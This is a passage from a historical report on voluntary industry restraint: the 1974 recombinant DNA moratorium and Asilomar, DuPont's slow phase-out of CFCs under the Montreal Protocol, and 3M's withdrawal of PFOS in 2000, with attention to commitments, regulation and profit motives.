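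The halt of 1974 was shorter and narrower than the guidelines, and less money was at stake, so scientists had less reason to cheat. There is also some evidence that even its critics complied. Watson, who called himself a "jackass" for signing the letter, complained about the wait, which he would hardly have done if he had gone ahead in secret. Berg's claim is therefore believable, but nobody could verify it.

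### Why the halt held

The field was small, and scientists who wanted to use the technique often had to ask its leaders for materials. Boyer's laboratory was a major source of the EcoRI enzyme, and Berg was constantly on the telephone with people who wanted supplies for what he called "some kind of horror experiment". The letter's signatories therefore had a good idea of who was planning which experiments.

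They also had influence over their colleagues' careers. Most biologists in the United States depended on NIH grants and on a handful of journals, three of which had published the letter. The NIH did not enforce the moratorium, but a scientist who broke it would later have needed the approval of people who had kept to it. The main competitors in gene cloning, Berg's group, Cohen and Boyer, had all signed. Their joint participation was the biggest difference from 1971, when Berg stopped alone and his rivals overtook him.

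The conference date meant that scientists gave up less by waiting. A scientist who cheated would gain a lead of only a few months, and that lead shrank as February approached. Schelling's advice to divide a large promise into small ones works in the same way, because a scientist who would not have trusted rivals to wait indefinitely could trust them to wait until the spring.

Scientists also feared outside control. At Asilomar, the British biologist Sydney Brenner repeatedly warned that the government might legislate if scientists did nothing. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* lists several of these conditions as making voluntary restraint more likely: a small field, the support of journals and respected scientists, and a government that looks ready to step in.

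### A patent filed during the moratorium

The moratorium covered experiments, not property rights. Niels Reimers, who managed patents at Stanford, read a May 1974 *New York Times* report that bacteria might one day produce insulin. He persuaded a hesitant Cohen that private industry should not be the only one to profit from university research. Cohen submitted the invention to Stanford's licensing office on 24 June, a month before the Berg letter appeared. The university applied for a patent in November, naming Cohen and Boyer as inventors.

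The timing of the patent application embarrassed Stanford. On 10 February 1975 Reimers wrote to an administrator about how the university's motives looked when it was also advising other scientists to "go slow". Cohen responded to such criticism by saying he would not profit personally from the patent. Morrow and another co-author, Robert Helling, refused to sign away their claims as inventors, and Morrow asked how anyone could patent work that the NIH had largely paid for. Berg knew of the application and feared that publicity would derail the discussion of safety. At Asilomar, Helling asked Cohen about the application and got no answer. On 31 March, a month after the conference, the patent office provisionally granted most of the claims on the process.

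The pattern of restrictions does not support the view that Cohen and Boyer signed the letter to hold back their rivals. The type 1 experiments were in Cohen's own field, antibiotic-resistance plasmids. Stanley Falkow, who helped assess the risks of such plasmids for Asilomar, complained that the strictest prohibitions fell on people who worked with microorganisms. But the patent meant that Stanford could profit from the technique while others were waiting to use it.

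Stanford later presented its patent as a safety measure. In June 1976 Cohen told a symposium that companies would have to follow the NIH guidelines to get a licence. This condition could have closed the gap in the guidelines, because a firm that could ignore the NIH would still have needed Stanford's permission. Yi finds little evidence that the condition had this effect, and points to the breach at UCSF.

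### The race for insulin

In April 1976 Boyer and a young investor, Robert Swanson, founded Genentech to commercialize the technique. It competed with Howard Goodman's team at UCSF and Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard to make human insulin in bacteria.

The guidelines required a P4 laboratory for cloning the natural human gene. Gilbert's team, caught up in the Cambridge dispute, could clone only rat genes, in a P4 laboratory in Britain. Goodman's team cloned the rat gene but ran into trouble over the uncertified plasmid, which also cast doubt on whether the team could patent its clones.

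Boyer didn't want to work under P4 conditions. In February 1977 he approached two scientists at the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles, Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura, who could build a gene from chemicals. The NIH restrictions addressed the danger that animal DNA might carry unknown viral sequences into live bacteria. A synthetic gene contained only what the chemists had put there, so the restrictions did not apply. The scientists tested the method on somatostatin, a smaller hormone than insulin, and announced their success in December 1977. In September 1978 they produced human insulin, and the drug company Eli Lilly signed a contract with Genentech. Riggs said that the controversy over recombinant DNA "actually influenced a change in the plan".

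The guidelines worked well in one respect. They made it harder to use the natural gene, which was riskier, and someone found a safer substitute in the synthetic gene. But they also affected who won, and Yi suggests that the result might have been different without Asilomar. The advantage didn't last long, because the NIH began relaxing its rules on the DNA of higher organisms within months.

Critics had expected companies to take advantage of their freedom from the NIH rules. Baltimore told Grace in an interview that everyone in the industry obeyed every recommendation of the NIH's advisory committee. Grace adds that companies had strong incentives to comply and more money to spend on safety than universities. Bills were before Congress until 1978, so an accident at one company could easily have led to a law covering the whole industry. However, Baltimore was recalling events from almost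 forty years earlier, and he had helped to organise Asilomar.

### How real were the dangers?

Grace investigated whether Asilomar deserved its reputation as a successful response to a new technology. She used published histories and interviewed Berg, Baltimore and the Harvard geneticist George Church. She concluded that the dangers the conference set out to prevent were "close to non-existent". Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had carried out hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. MIRI, which published the study, noted that nobody had separately vetted its basic conclusions.

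This does not prove that the halt was a mistake. Berg told Grace that most committee members thought the experiments carried little or no risk, but none of them could say that the risk was zero. A brief delay can be justified even if the disaster it guards against is unlikely. Scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known better. Berg thought they had overestimated the risks but were sensible to be careful when they had no data, while Watson called the moratorium a "silly emotional response".

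The safeguards also might not have worked against a real danger. The weakened strains of *E. coli* needed nutrients that they were not supposed to find outside the laboratory, but Church and his colleagues later showed that some could live on the contents of burst wild *E. coli*, which are common in guts and sewers. Grace points out that a partial safeguard may be worth little in the worst case. If a deadly organism would otherwise escape about once a month, halving the chance of escape would delay it by only about another month. The clearest benefit of Asilomar was better general laboratory safety. Many newcomers to the field had trained as chemists and were not used to handling dangerous microbes.

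### What the scientists left out

Baltimore opened the conference by excluding two subjects, human genetic engineering and the use of the technique in weapons. The organisers had briefly considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and who should control research, but left him out. Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy, complained that the organisers had looked only at experiments the participants wanted to do and ignored commercial uses. The Asilomar statement warned that large-scale use in industry might cause serious problems, but the conference did not discuss who would own the technique or profit from it.

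Berg and Baltimore credited the conference's success to its narrow agenda. The participants could agree in four days on laboratory precautions such as gloves and air pressure, but probably not on eugenics. The exclusion of weapons looks worse in hindsight, because it emerged after the fall of the Soviet Union that recombinant DNA had been used to engineer biological weapons. The participants felt that they had no control over such programmes, and they may have been right, though one of their working groups had recommended a treaty to ban them.

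Berg sometimes doubted that he had done the right thing. In a television interview in March 1977, when he was spending much of his time fighting proposed laws, he said he did not know whether he would do it again. Later he took pride in Asilomar and believed that the scientists had earned the public's trust by raising the alarm themselves.

Berg doubted that others could repeat the Asilomar meeting on every subject. He thought such a meeting suits a scientific question, such as how to contain a bacterium, but not a dispute over values, such as the one about stem cells. He also thought that publicly funded scientists should find common cause with the public before commercial interests become involved. The astronomer Martin Rees likewise suspected that a voluntary consensus would now be harder to reach, because the field is larger and more competitive. Berg's own committee had little time to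 spare, since Stanford filed its patent application four months after his letter appeared.

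## DuPont and the end of CFCs, 1974–1996

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used to cool refrigerators and propel hairspray, had been on sale for decades when two chemists warned about them in the summer of 1974. Unlike the biologists who halted some of their DNA experiments that summer, DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, had factories, customers and revenue to protect. In 1975 it promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. It announced a phase-out almost thirteen years later, in March 1988, and was still making CFCs in 1995.

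### What CFCs did, and how they destroy ozone

General Motors' laboratories developed CFCs in the 1920s. The new compounds were cheap, nonflammable and nontoxic. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, car air conditioners, aerosol cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronic circuits. DuPont sold them as Freon. By the mid-1970s it had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997). DuPont sold about $600 million worth of CFCs a year in the late 1980s, but Falkner, in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, puts their share of its 1987 revenue at only 2 percent.

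CFCs are safe in a kitchen because they hardly react with anything, but for the same reason they survive long enough to reach the upper atmosphere. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, then worked out where they would end up. CFCs drift into the stratosphere, where ozone, a form of oxygen with three atoms to a molecule, absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light. The ultraviolet light breaks up the CFC molecules and frees chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone in two steps:

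Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom first takes an oxygen atom from ozone, forming chlorine monoxide. The chlorine monoxide then reacts with a free oxygen atom. The two oxygen atoms pair up and leave the chlorine to react with more ozone, so a single chlorine atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. More ultraviolet light then reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts.

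*A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* (Gareau 2010) cites an estimate that even if CFC emissions ended immediately, ozone loss would roughly double over one or two decades, and recovery would then take 50 to 100 years. A company that stopped only after seeing damage would therefore cause much more damage than it had seen.

### The promise of the mid-1970s

DuPont promised in 1974 to stop producing any CFCs shown to be harmful, according to *DuPont and the Limits of Corporate Environmentalism* (2019). The best-known version of the promise is a newspaper advertisement of 30 June 1975, quoted in *Du Pont*, a hostile case study by the campaign group Greenpeace. The company wrote that if reputable evidence showed that some of the compounds caused a health hazard by depleting ozone, "we are prepared to stop production of the offending compounds".

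The advertisement did not specify how much ozone had to disappear or who would decide whether the evidence was reputable, so DuPont could decide for itself whether the promise applied. Schelling's remedy would have been a threshold that outsiders could check, such as a National Academy of Sciences forecast of a 5 percent ozone loss. But the Academy's forecast fell from about 16 percent around 1980 to 2 to 4 percent in 1982 and 1983. With that threshold, DuPont would have had to shut its plants on the first forecast and could have complained about it three years later. The promise's one strength was that it was public and in writing, so others could hold the company to it.

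Meanwhile, DuPont campaigned against regulation. It and other producers put $3–5 million into academic research on the ozone theory, and DuPont asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results. It warned that CFCs supported $8 billion a year of economic activity and 200,000 jobs. According to Greenpeace, about two weeks after the advertisement, a trade magazine quoted DuPont's chairman as calling the theory "a load of rubbish".

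Some of DuPont's customers began giving up CFCs before the government required it. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a maker of household products, announced that it would phase out CFCs in its aerosols, and other large consumer goods companies followed. Their decisions put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Other propellants already existed, so aerosol makers could switch fairly easily, and shoppers were turning against CFCs. The federal government banned nonessential aerosol uses in 1978, after much of the market had already switched.

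European producers, including Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) in Britain and Atochem in France, kept selling CFCs for aerosols. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that DuPont and its domestic competitors lost 20 percent of the world market because of the American action. It also left them with idle capacity, which kept prices down. By the mid-1980s, growing use in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the fall in aerosols, so the American action had delayed damage to the ozone layer by only a few years.

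### Why DuPont shelved its substitutes

In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to extend the restrictions to other uses. DuPont helped to set up the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of producers and users, to oppose the proposal. Lobbying was hardly necessary, because the new Reagan administration had little interest in further regulation and the Academy was lowering its forecasts.

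By then DuPont's chemists had identified several replacements for CFCs, but all were too toxic or too expensive. Estimates of DuPont's spending on this research range from $3–4 million a year to Falkner's figure of about $70 million over the second half of the 1970s. DuPont stopped funding the research in the early 1980s, and ICI dropped its own in 1981. Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

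Heckert's point also explains why DuPont gained little by stopping alone. In the two-firm example at the start of this report, a substitute had a fixed value to the firm that paused, but DuPont's substitutes would have been worth very little while ICI and Atochem still offered cheap CFCs, and a great deal once nobody did.

### The change of position in 1986

In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon called the ozone hole. No model had predicted a drop so large or so fast, and scientists disagreed about whether chlorine or some natural process had caused it. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, tested what would happen if CFC production kept growing, and found a significant loss of ozone in almost every scenario. They concluded that production should not rise above its existing level, and senior managers agreed. That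 September DuPont publicly supported an international limit.

DuPont did not consider this the evidence its promise had referred to. Its officials argued that emissions at their current level posed no imminent hazard and that the danger would come from further growth. But they understood that a cap would probably lead to a phase-out, because customers in growing markets would not keep using a product that might run short.

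Accounts differ on how DuPont treated its allies. Falkner writes that DuPont single-handedly destroyed industry's united front. Maxwell and Briscoe, who interviewed DuPont officials, found that the company worked to persuade the Alliance to change its position and waited for the Alliance to announce the change before announcing its own. Steed also tried to persuade other chemical producers through their trade association. The Europeans suspected that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough in substitutes, and they accepted a limit only if it allowed some growth.

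### The Montreal Protocol

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It covered five CFCs and three halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. The original terms, according to a Clinton White House summary, required countries to freeze CFC production at the 1986 level by 1989 and halve it by 1998. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs and halons per head had ten more years. Expert panels would regularly review the science and the available substitutes so that governments could tighten the limits.

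The treaty also contained trade measures, which, according to Gareau, many regard as its main means of enforcement. One year after the treaty took effect, members could no longer import the controlled chemicals from non-members. After about four years, they also had to stop importing products containing those chemicals from non-members. A country that stayed out to take over members' business would therefore have been shut out of most of its export markets.

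DuPont supported the treaty but preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the EPA wanted one of ten. DuPont's support depended on assurances from American negotiators that no clause would give European producers an advantage. Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations. Once governments had signed, it and the other leading producers declared their support.

### Twenty days in March 1988

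On 22 February 1988, Senators Robert Stafford, Max Baucus and Dave Durenberger wrote to DuPont and challenged it to keep its promise. Heckert replied on 4 March that the promise still stood but that scientific evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer* reported the exchange.

On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, an international team of scientists assembled by NASA, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent, and by up to 6 percent in winter. Most models had predicted such losses only much later. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. He and Steed recommended that DuPont end nearly all of its CFC production, and senior managers accepted the recommendation within a week.

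DuPont announced its decision to phase out CFCs on 24 March, twenty days after Heckert's refusal and nine days after the panel's report. It now argued that the treaty did not go far enough. Its own analysis found that even a faster version of the Montreal limits would let the rate of ozone destruction more than double over the next century, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. The company set a goal of "an orderly transition to the total phase-out" and urged other producers to join it, but it gave no date.

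A group of its customers made a more definite commitment in April, when 15 makers of foam food containers agreed to give up the most destructive CFCs by the end of the year, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*. They already had substitutes. DuPont had introduced new blowing agents for foam packaging and new solvents for cleaning circuits, but for refrigeration it had only candidates, which it expected would need at least five years of testing and construction. It had also recently found that another promising solvent for electronics was highly toxic to laboratory animals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*.

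### From the announcement to the end of production

DuPont later set a date and then moved it three times. The table compares its plans with what the treaty required of industrial countries at the time.

| When | DuPont's planned end of CFC production | Treaty requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Around the turn of the century | 50% cut by 1998 |
| October 1991 | 1996 | Phase-out by 2000 |
| 1993 | End of 1994 | Phase-out by 1996 |
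| Early 1994 | End of 1995 | Phase-out by 1996 |

DuPont accelerated its CFC phase-out in October 1991 after new evidence that ozone was disappearing faster than expected, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991). DuPont also encouraged the EPA to move up the legal deadline, and President George Bush soon announced that the United States would stop CFC production by the end of 1995.

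DuPont's last change to its schedule extended CFC production rather than ending it sooner. About 140 million American cars had air conditioners that ran on CFCs, and car makers did not plan to introduce a different coolant until 1994. They lobbied for more supplies. The government feared that higher repair bills would anger drivers, so it asked DuPont to continue production for another year. Supermarket News reported that the company was doing so only at the EPA's request. Joseph Glas, who ran the business, said it was "not a decision we made lightly". DuPont had expected demand for CFCs to fall faster than it did.

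Nearly thirteen years passed between the advertisement of 1975 and the announcement of 1988, and almost eight more between the announcement and the end of 1995. The second period is easier to defend, because hospitals, shops and households owned refrigeration equipment that needed CFCs, and DuPont was building plants to make the replacements. By the mid-1990s it reported that it had cut production for sale by 75 percent since 1986. In the first period, DuPont let its research on substitutes lapse for several years in the early 1980s, and it might have been able to stop sooner if it had continued that research.

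Only part of the phase-out was voluntary in the sense of going beyond the law. From March 1988 until June 1990, DuPont was aiming at a complete halt while the treaty required only a 50 percent cut. Governments meeting in London in June 1990 then agreed to end CFC production by 2000. After that, DuPont went beyond the law only by planning to stop before the deadline, and after the government's request it no longer planned to stop before the American one. Its plans were also limited geographically. Greenpeace quotes an April 1992 advertisement in which DuPont promised to stop selling CFCs as soon as possible in the "US and other developed countries".

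### Scientific evidence as the motive

DuPont maintained that it had followed the science. Glas (1988) wrote in *Du Pont's position on CFCs* that the company's view had developed with the best available scientific information. Another DuPont official, Dwight Bedsole, told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision.

The dates partly support this account. DuPont reversed a written statement by its chairman within days of the panel's report, on the advice of a scientist who had served on the panel. It endorsed a complete phase-out six months before the head of the EPA did. Its inaction in the early 1980s also fits, because scientists were then lowering their estimates of ozone depletion.

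But the science cannot explain why DuPont acted at the point it did. In June 1986, its own models had predicted serious ozone losses. In the autumn of 1987, aircraft over Antarctica detected chlorine monoxide, the product of the first step in the reaction, which strongly suggested that chlorine was destroying the ozone there. The following March, Heckert still saw no need for deep cuts. Falkner adds that the panel's report did not conclusively prove that CFCs caused the losses. DuPont could have kept defending the Montreal limits as a reasonable compromise, as Falkner says most industrial users did.

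DuPont was also slower to accept evidence against its new products. Many of the first substitutes were hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which still destroy ozone, though only 2 to 10 percent as much as CFCs. When environmental groups proposed banning many of them, DuPont told Congress to be sceptical of claims that other technologies could replace them. Its argument was reasonable, since without HCFCs some users would have kept using CFCs for longer. But DuPont had just invested in HCFCs, and at a treaty meeting in 1992 it and Atochem helped to secure a late deadline for phasing them out.

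### Profit from substitutes

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that regulation gave DuPont a chance to replace a low-profit business with a more profitable one. CFCs had become a commodity, with too many factories and large discounts for big buyers. In the early 1980s they earned DuPont about 3 percent of sales after tax, which would be $18 million a year on sales of $600 million. The company expected the replacements to sell for five to ten times the price of the most common CFCs. At five times the price, it could lose 80 percent of its volume and take in the same revenue. Customers would accept the higher price because the coolant was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator.

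Patent expiry can't explain why DuPont gave up CFCs when it did, though observers have sometimes said that it quit because its patents were running out. The CFC patents had lapsed in the 1940s, and DuPont's officials denied that the expiry had influenced them. New patents are a more plausible motive. Mostafa Tolba, who headed the UN Environment Programme, noted that CFCs no longer had patent protection and that companies wanted to sell newer, more profitable compounds. DuPont patented a process for making two HCFCs in 1988. Two years later in London, industrial countries protected the large producers' technology by rejecting developing countries' demands for compulsory licences.

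DuPont's spending on CFC substitutes closely tracked the treaty. The company revived its research in 1986, spent over $30 million on it in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989, and had invested more than $500 million in alternatives by 1993. It evidently invested once it could expect governments to create the market, since it would have spent more before 1986 if it had been eager to sell substitutes regardless of regulation.

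Still, the investment was risky. CFC earnings of $18 million a year would have taken about 28 years to cover the $500 million. DuPont lost some of the customers it had hoped to keep, because electronics firms switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that left circuit boards needing no cleaning. Congress limited HCFCs and taxed the windfall profits producers made on CFCs as supplies shrank. Falkner concludes that producers never found a solution that benefited them on every count. The prospect of profit made the phase-out bearable and perhaps attractive, but DuPont could not have been sure of that profit in March 1988, with five years of safety tests ahead.

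### The threat of an American law

DuPont had learned from the aerosol ban what happens when one country regulates alone. In 1986 Steed and the director of the Alliance both believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless industry acted. A treaty would also bind ICI and Atochem, and its terms would probably be milder than the EPA's. This reasoning explains, better than any other account, why DuPont called for international limits and why it did so when Washington was becoming more hostile to CFCs. It is also consistent with DuPont's insistence on equal treatment with European producers.

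The Montreal Protocol had weakened this motive by March 1988 but had not removed it. Bills before Congress would have gone further than the treaty, and DuPont's managers knew that the panel's findings would speed up the legal timetable. By announcing their withdrawal first, they gained public credit and influence over the schedule. The company's vice-president for external affairs had warned that other producers might announce their withdrawal if DuPont did not.

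Fear of lawsuits may have contributed to DuPont's decision. The company had promised in writing to stop if its product proved harmful, and selling CFCs after the report would have looked bad in court. But a patient could hardly have proved that one company's CFCs had caused a particular skin cancer, so regulators were probably the more immediate threat.

### Pressure from industrial users

Falkner pays more attention than most writers to the companies that bought CFCs. Their decisions affected the speed of the phase-out but do not explain why DuPont announced it. Most users took little part in the dispute until after the Montreal Protocol, and many of them disliked DuPont's decision. The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes* reported their concern that no alternative was as efficient and durable as existing compounds. Makers of refrigerators and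 cars wanted assurances that replacements would be available.

Later, some industries that used CFCs sped up the phase-out, while others slowed it. World consumption of CFC-113, a solvent used in electronics, fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992, although experts had expected it to be one of the hardest CFCs to replace. The telephone company AT&T and its partner Petroferm had announced a substitute based on a natural product in 1988. The refrigeration and air conditioning industry increased its use of ozone-depleting chemicals from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to over 480,000 in 1990. It relied on the chemical companies for a replacement, and its slow progress contributed to the extra year of production in 1995.

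The dates suggest that DuPont turned to a treaty in 1986 mainly because it expected an American law, and that it was able to do so because CFCs earned little and it had a head start on substitutes. The Ozone Trends Panel's findings then made DuPont's position of early March 1988 untenable. The company's officials may well have been sincere about the science, but for more than a decade DuPont had set a standard of proof for giving up CFCs, and it did not have to act on that standard until it had an alternative to making them.

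### What the other producers did

In late 1987 and early 1988, thirteen CFC producers from around the world set up joint programmes to test the toxicity and environmental effects of possible substitutes. They did this after the treaty but before DuPont's announcement, so the treaty prompted the programmes rather than the announcement. The treaty had made it likely that everyone would soon need replacements, and shared safety tests saved each firm money without revealing its manufacturing secrets.

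ICI saw nothing dramatic in DuPont's decision. Mike Harris of ICI said it had been "quite clear" that CFCs would eventually disappear. ICI was already developing HFC-134a, a chlorine-free coolant, and was racing DuPont to produce it commercially. Allied-Signal, the second-largest American producer, was also testing replacements and joined Atochem in a research programme. Pennwalt, a smaller American firm, tried to compete in the new markets for refrigerants and foam. Gareau reports that Pennwalt and the two other smallest American producers had all been sold by 1989. The cost of the new technology favoured large companies, and in this respect the treaty raised rivals' costs whether or not DuPont intended it to.

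The German firm Hoechst responded more clearly to DuPont, though it was also under other pressure. In December 1988, nine months after DuPont's announcement, Hoechst said it supported an eventual phase-out. A parliamentary commission had just called for a 95 percent cut, and Greenpeace was campaigning against the company. In April 1989 Hoechst brought its target forward to 1995, and Solvay, Germany's only other producer, adopted the same date. Hoechst stopped producing CFCs in 1994, before any other chemical company. CFCs made up only 0.5 percent of its turnover, so it had even less to lose than DuPont.

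DuPont's announcement had more effect on governments than on competitors. Once the largest producer had declared a complete phase-out feasible, it became much harder to argue that modern life depended on CFCs. Lee Thomas, the head of the EPA, called the announcement "an unmistakable signal" that substitutes could soon be available. In September 1988 he called for a complete phase-out for the first time (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1988). After its own producers changed their position, Germany then pressed the European Community to set an early date.

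DuPont supplied only about a quarter of the world market. If it had stopped making CFCs alone, European producers had enough spare capacity to take over many of its customers, and at least one industry representative expected other companies to fill the gap. The treaty capped total production in each member country, so competitors could not expand freely, and its trade measures discouraged others from setting up as suppliers outside it. After the American aerosol ban in the 1970s, world production dipped but recovered within a decade, whereas under the treaty countries eliminated about 95 percent of CFC use. Better substitutes and stronger evidence helped, but companies would have had much less reason to develop the substitutes without a guaranteed end to CFCs.

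### Methyl bromide: the same treaty without a profitable substitute

The treaty later covered methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to sterilise soil before planting strawberries and tomatoes. The United States used about 25,000 tonnes in 1991, almost 40 percent of the world total. Gareau cites an estimate that each 10 percent cut in methyl bromide emissions could, under certain conditions, protect as much ozone as phasing out CFCs three years earlier.

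Unlike the CFC producers, the producers of methyl bromide had no plans to sell alternatives, so they had nothing to gain from a phase-out. They included Atochem, which also made CFCs, and Ethyl, which had once sold the lead additive for petrol. Some of them sat on the treaty's technical committee for methyl bromide, where they fought for a finding that no alternatives existed. In 1998 the committee nevertheless reported that there were alternatives for 95 percent of uses.

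In 1997 governments agreed to phase out methyl bromide in industrial countries by 2005, but with easier exemptions than for CFCs. A CFC use had to be critical for health, safety or "the functioning of society", whereas for methyl bromide a government could argue that its farmers would suffer a significant market disruption. American strawberry growers feared losing sales to competitors in China and elsewhere. In 2003 the US delegation warned that refusing its exemptions could destroy support for the treaty at home, and other governments reluctantly granted it almost 10,000 tonnes for 2005. American exemptions were still over 5,000 tonnes in 2007, and by 2009 the United States had more than 90 percent of the world total.

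The comparison supports Maxwell and Briscoe's emphasis on profit, since both chemicals came under the same treaty. The technical committee had found substitutes for nearly every use of methyl bromide, but the companies that would lose methyl bromide sales did not stand to sell the substitutes. The comparison does not isolate the effect of profit, however, because methyl bromide also had a well-organised farm lobby and attracted less public pressure. Nor does ending production always require a profitable substitute. Countries ended halon production by 1994, before manufacturers had fully commercialised chemical replacements, because users had large stocks and could avoid releasing the gas unnecessarily.

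## 3M's withdrawal from PFOS in 2000

On 16 May 2000 the American manufacturer 3M announced that it would stop making PFOS, the chemical behind its Scotchgard stain repellents, and the related chemical PFOA. DuPont had announced its exit from CFCs only after a treaty limited its rivals too, but 3M's competitors were free to make both chemicals. DuPont began making its own PFOA, and Chinese factories later produced PFOS. Even so, the level of PFOS in Americans' blood fell by more than 85 percent in under two decades.

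### Chemicals that do not break down

PFOS (perfluorooctane sulfonate) and PFOA (perfluorooctanoic acid) belong to the PFAS, a family of thousands of compounds. Both have a chain of eight carbon atoms, with fluorine where a fat would have hydrogen, and an acid group at one end. The chain repels water and grease, so manufacturers put PFOS compounds into firefighting foam and coatings for carpets, clothes and food packaging. They used PFOA mainly to help make plastics such as Teflon.

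The carbon-fluorine bonds in PFOS are so strong that neither bacteria nor the human body can break it down, and people excrete it very slowly. Charles Auer, who ran the EPA's chemical control division, put its half-life in humans at four years in *Phaseout of PFOS* (2000), an email to foreign regulators. At that rate, a person who takes in the same tiny amount every day will eventually carry nearly six years' worth of it (4 ÷ ln 2 ≈ 5.8).

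3M learned in 1997 that the blood supply contained traces of both chemicals, according to Minnesota Public Radio (2005). Researchers then found PFOS in fish, birds and marine mammals around the world. It also turned up in undosed laboratory rats, because their feed contained fish meal. When 3M gave pregnant rats about 3.2 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, most of their pups died within four days.

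Higgins (2003), in *3M and the Withdrawal of PFOS*, put the doses toxic to rats many orders of magnitude above the highest likely human exposure. But the EPA's preliminary assessment found that the safety margin might be too small for workers and possibly for the general public, though Auer warned of "considerable uncertainty" in the analysis.

### What 3M gave up, and why

The products brought in about 2 percent of 3M's annual sales of nearly $16 billion, or roughly $320 million. In its press release, 3M (2000) said that about 1,500 of its 71,000 employees had jobs connected with the products and that it expected a one-time charge of about $200 million. edie's *Phase-out of POP-like chemical turns spotlight on fluorocarbons* reported that 3M's share price rose by $4.125 that day to $90.06.

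Charles Reich, an executive vice president, said the products were safe and that the decision rested on "principles of responsible environmental management". The EPA at first praised 3M for coming forward voluntarily, though its statement also mentioned negotiations. Two days later, agency officials told the *New York Times* that they had pressed 3M to find a solution and would have taken steps to remove the product if the company had not acted. 3M replied that it had negotiated with the agency but made the decision itself. One employee joked about how many hamburgers he would have to eat, wrappers included, before he got sick, in an email forwarding the article to colleagues (Sloan, 2000, *The New York Times Article Today about the EPA's Version*).

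The EPA was willing to act but had little power to act quickly. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, it could ban a chemical already on the market only by showing an unreasonable risk, after weighing the chemical's benefits, the available substitutes and the economic cost. The agency had spent nearly ten years and compiled a 45,000-page record to ban asbestos, but a federal appeals court struck down the ban in 1991. Auer admitted on the day of 3M's announcement that regulation of PFOS would have been "difficult and time consuming at best". 3M could probably have sold PFOS for years while the agency built its case.

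Higgins concluded from this that 3M mainly wanted to do "the right thing". He noted that it had shared its blood findings with the EPA before the law clearly required it to. But he relied heavily on interviews with 3M, the EPA and a former environmental lawyer, and other evidence is less favorable to the company. Rich Purdy, a 3M scientist, resigned in February 2000, partly because he believed the company had not reported all its findings to the EPA. The agency later took action against 3M for reporting chemical risks late, and several of the violations concerned PFOS and PFOA, according to an EPA statement reposted by Nexreg.

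Higgins gave lawsuits only a minor role, since nobody had shown harm at the levels then found in people. But he pointed out that those levels would rise if production continued, and that a plaintiff needs to show only that harm is more likely than not. 3M later agreed to pay more than $10 billion to public water systems and, in late 2026, up to $7.35 billion to people who said contaminated groundwater had made them ill, according to CBS News' *3M agrees to pay over $7 billion to settle PFAS groundwater contamination*. Together the two sums equal more than fifty years of the abandoned products' sales, before inflation. The 2026 settlement mainly concerned the compounds 3M had given up in 2000, and the company did not admit liability, according to RTTNews' *3M To Settle PFAS-related Personal Injury Claims* (2026).

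3M could not have foreseen those amounts in 2000, but it knew that a product worth 2 percent of its sales was building up in the general population's blood, and that each further year of production would add to the claims. Pressure from the EPA probably explains the timing, because 3M had already been looking for alternatives and decided to stop within weeks of the agency demanding a solution.

### A deadline partly kept

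3M promised to "substantially phase out production by the end of the year", though Auer expected it to need longer for some critical uses, such as firefighting foam. It stopped making PFOS in the United States in 2000 but did not end worldwide production of the whole group of chemicals until the end of 2002, two years after the original date. That was still much faster than a contested ban would have been. 3M also went on making PFOA until 2002, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Says DuPont Withheld Chemical’s Danger*.

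3M's exit also made PFOS easier to regulate. While 3M was selling PFOS, the EPA would have had to prove an unreasonable risk to stop it. Once 3M had left the market, the agency could treat most uses as new and restrict them with much less evidence. In March and December 2002, it published "significant new use rules" for PFOS and related chemicals, which require a company to notify the agency before making or importing a chemical for a use that has ceased. This gives the agency time to review the plan, and it made 3M's voluntary halt harder to reverse.

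### Rivals: substitutes, PFOA and China

3M was the only American maker of PFOS and apparently the dominant one worldwide. Auer thought there might be PFOS plants in Italy, Germany, Japan and Russia, and the EPA planned to ask other manufacturers to join the phase-out. Within months, 3M and several competitors had introduced alternatives that did not contain PFOS. Many of 3M's customers therefore switched to these alternatives instead of buying PFOS from another manufacturer.

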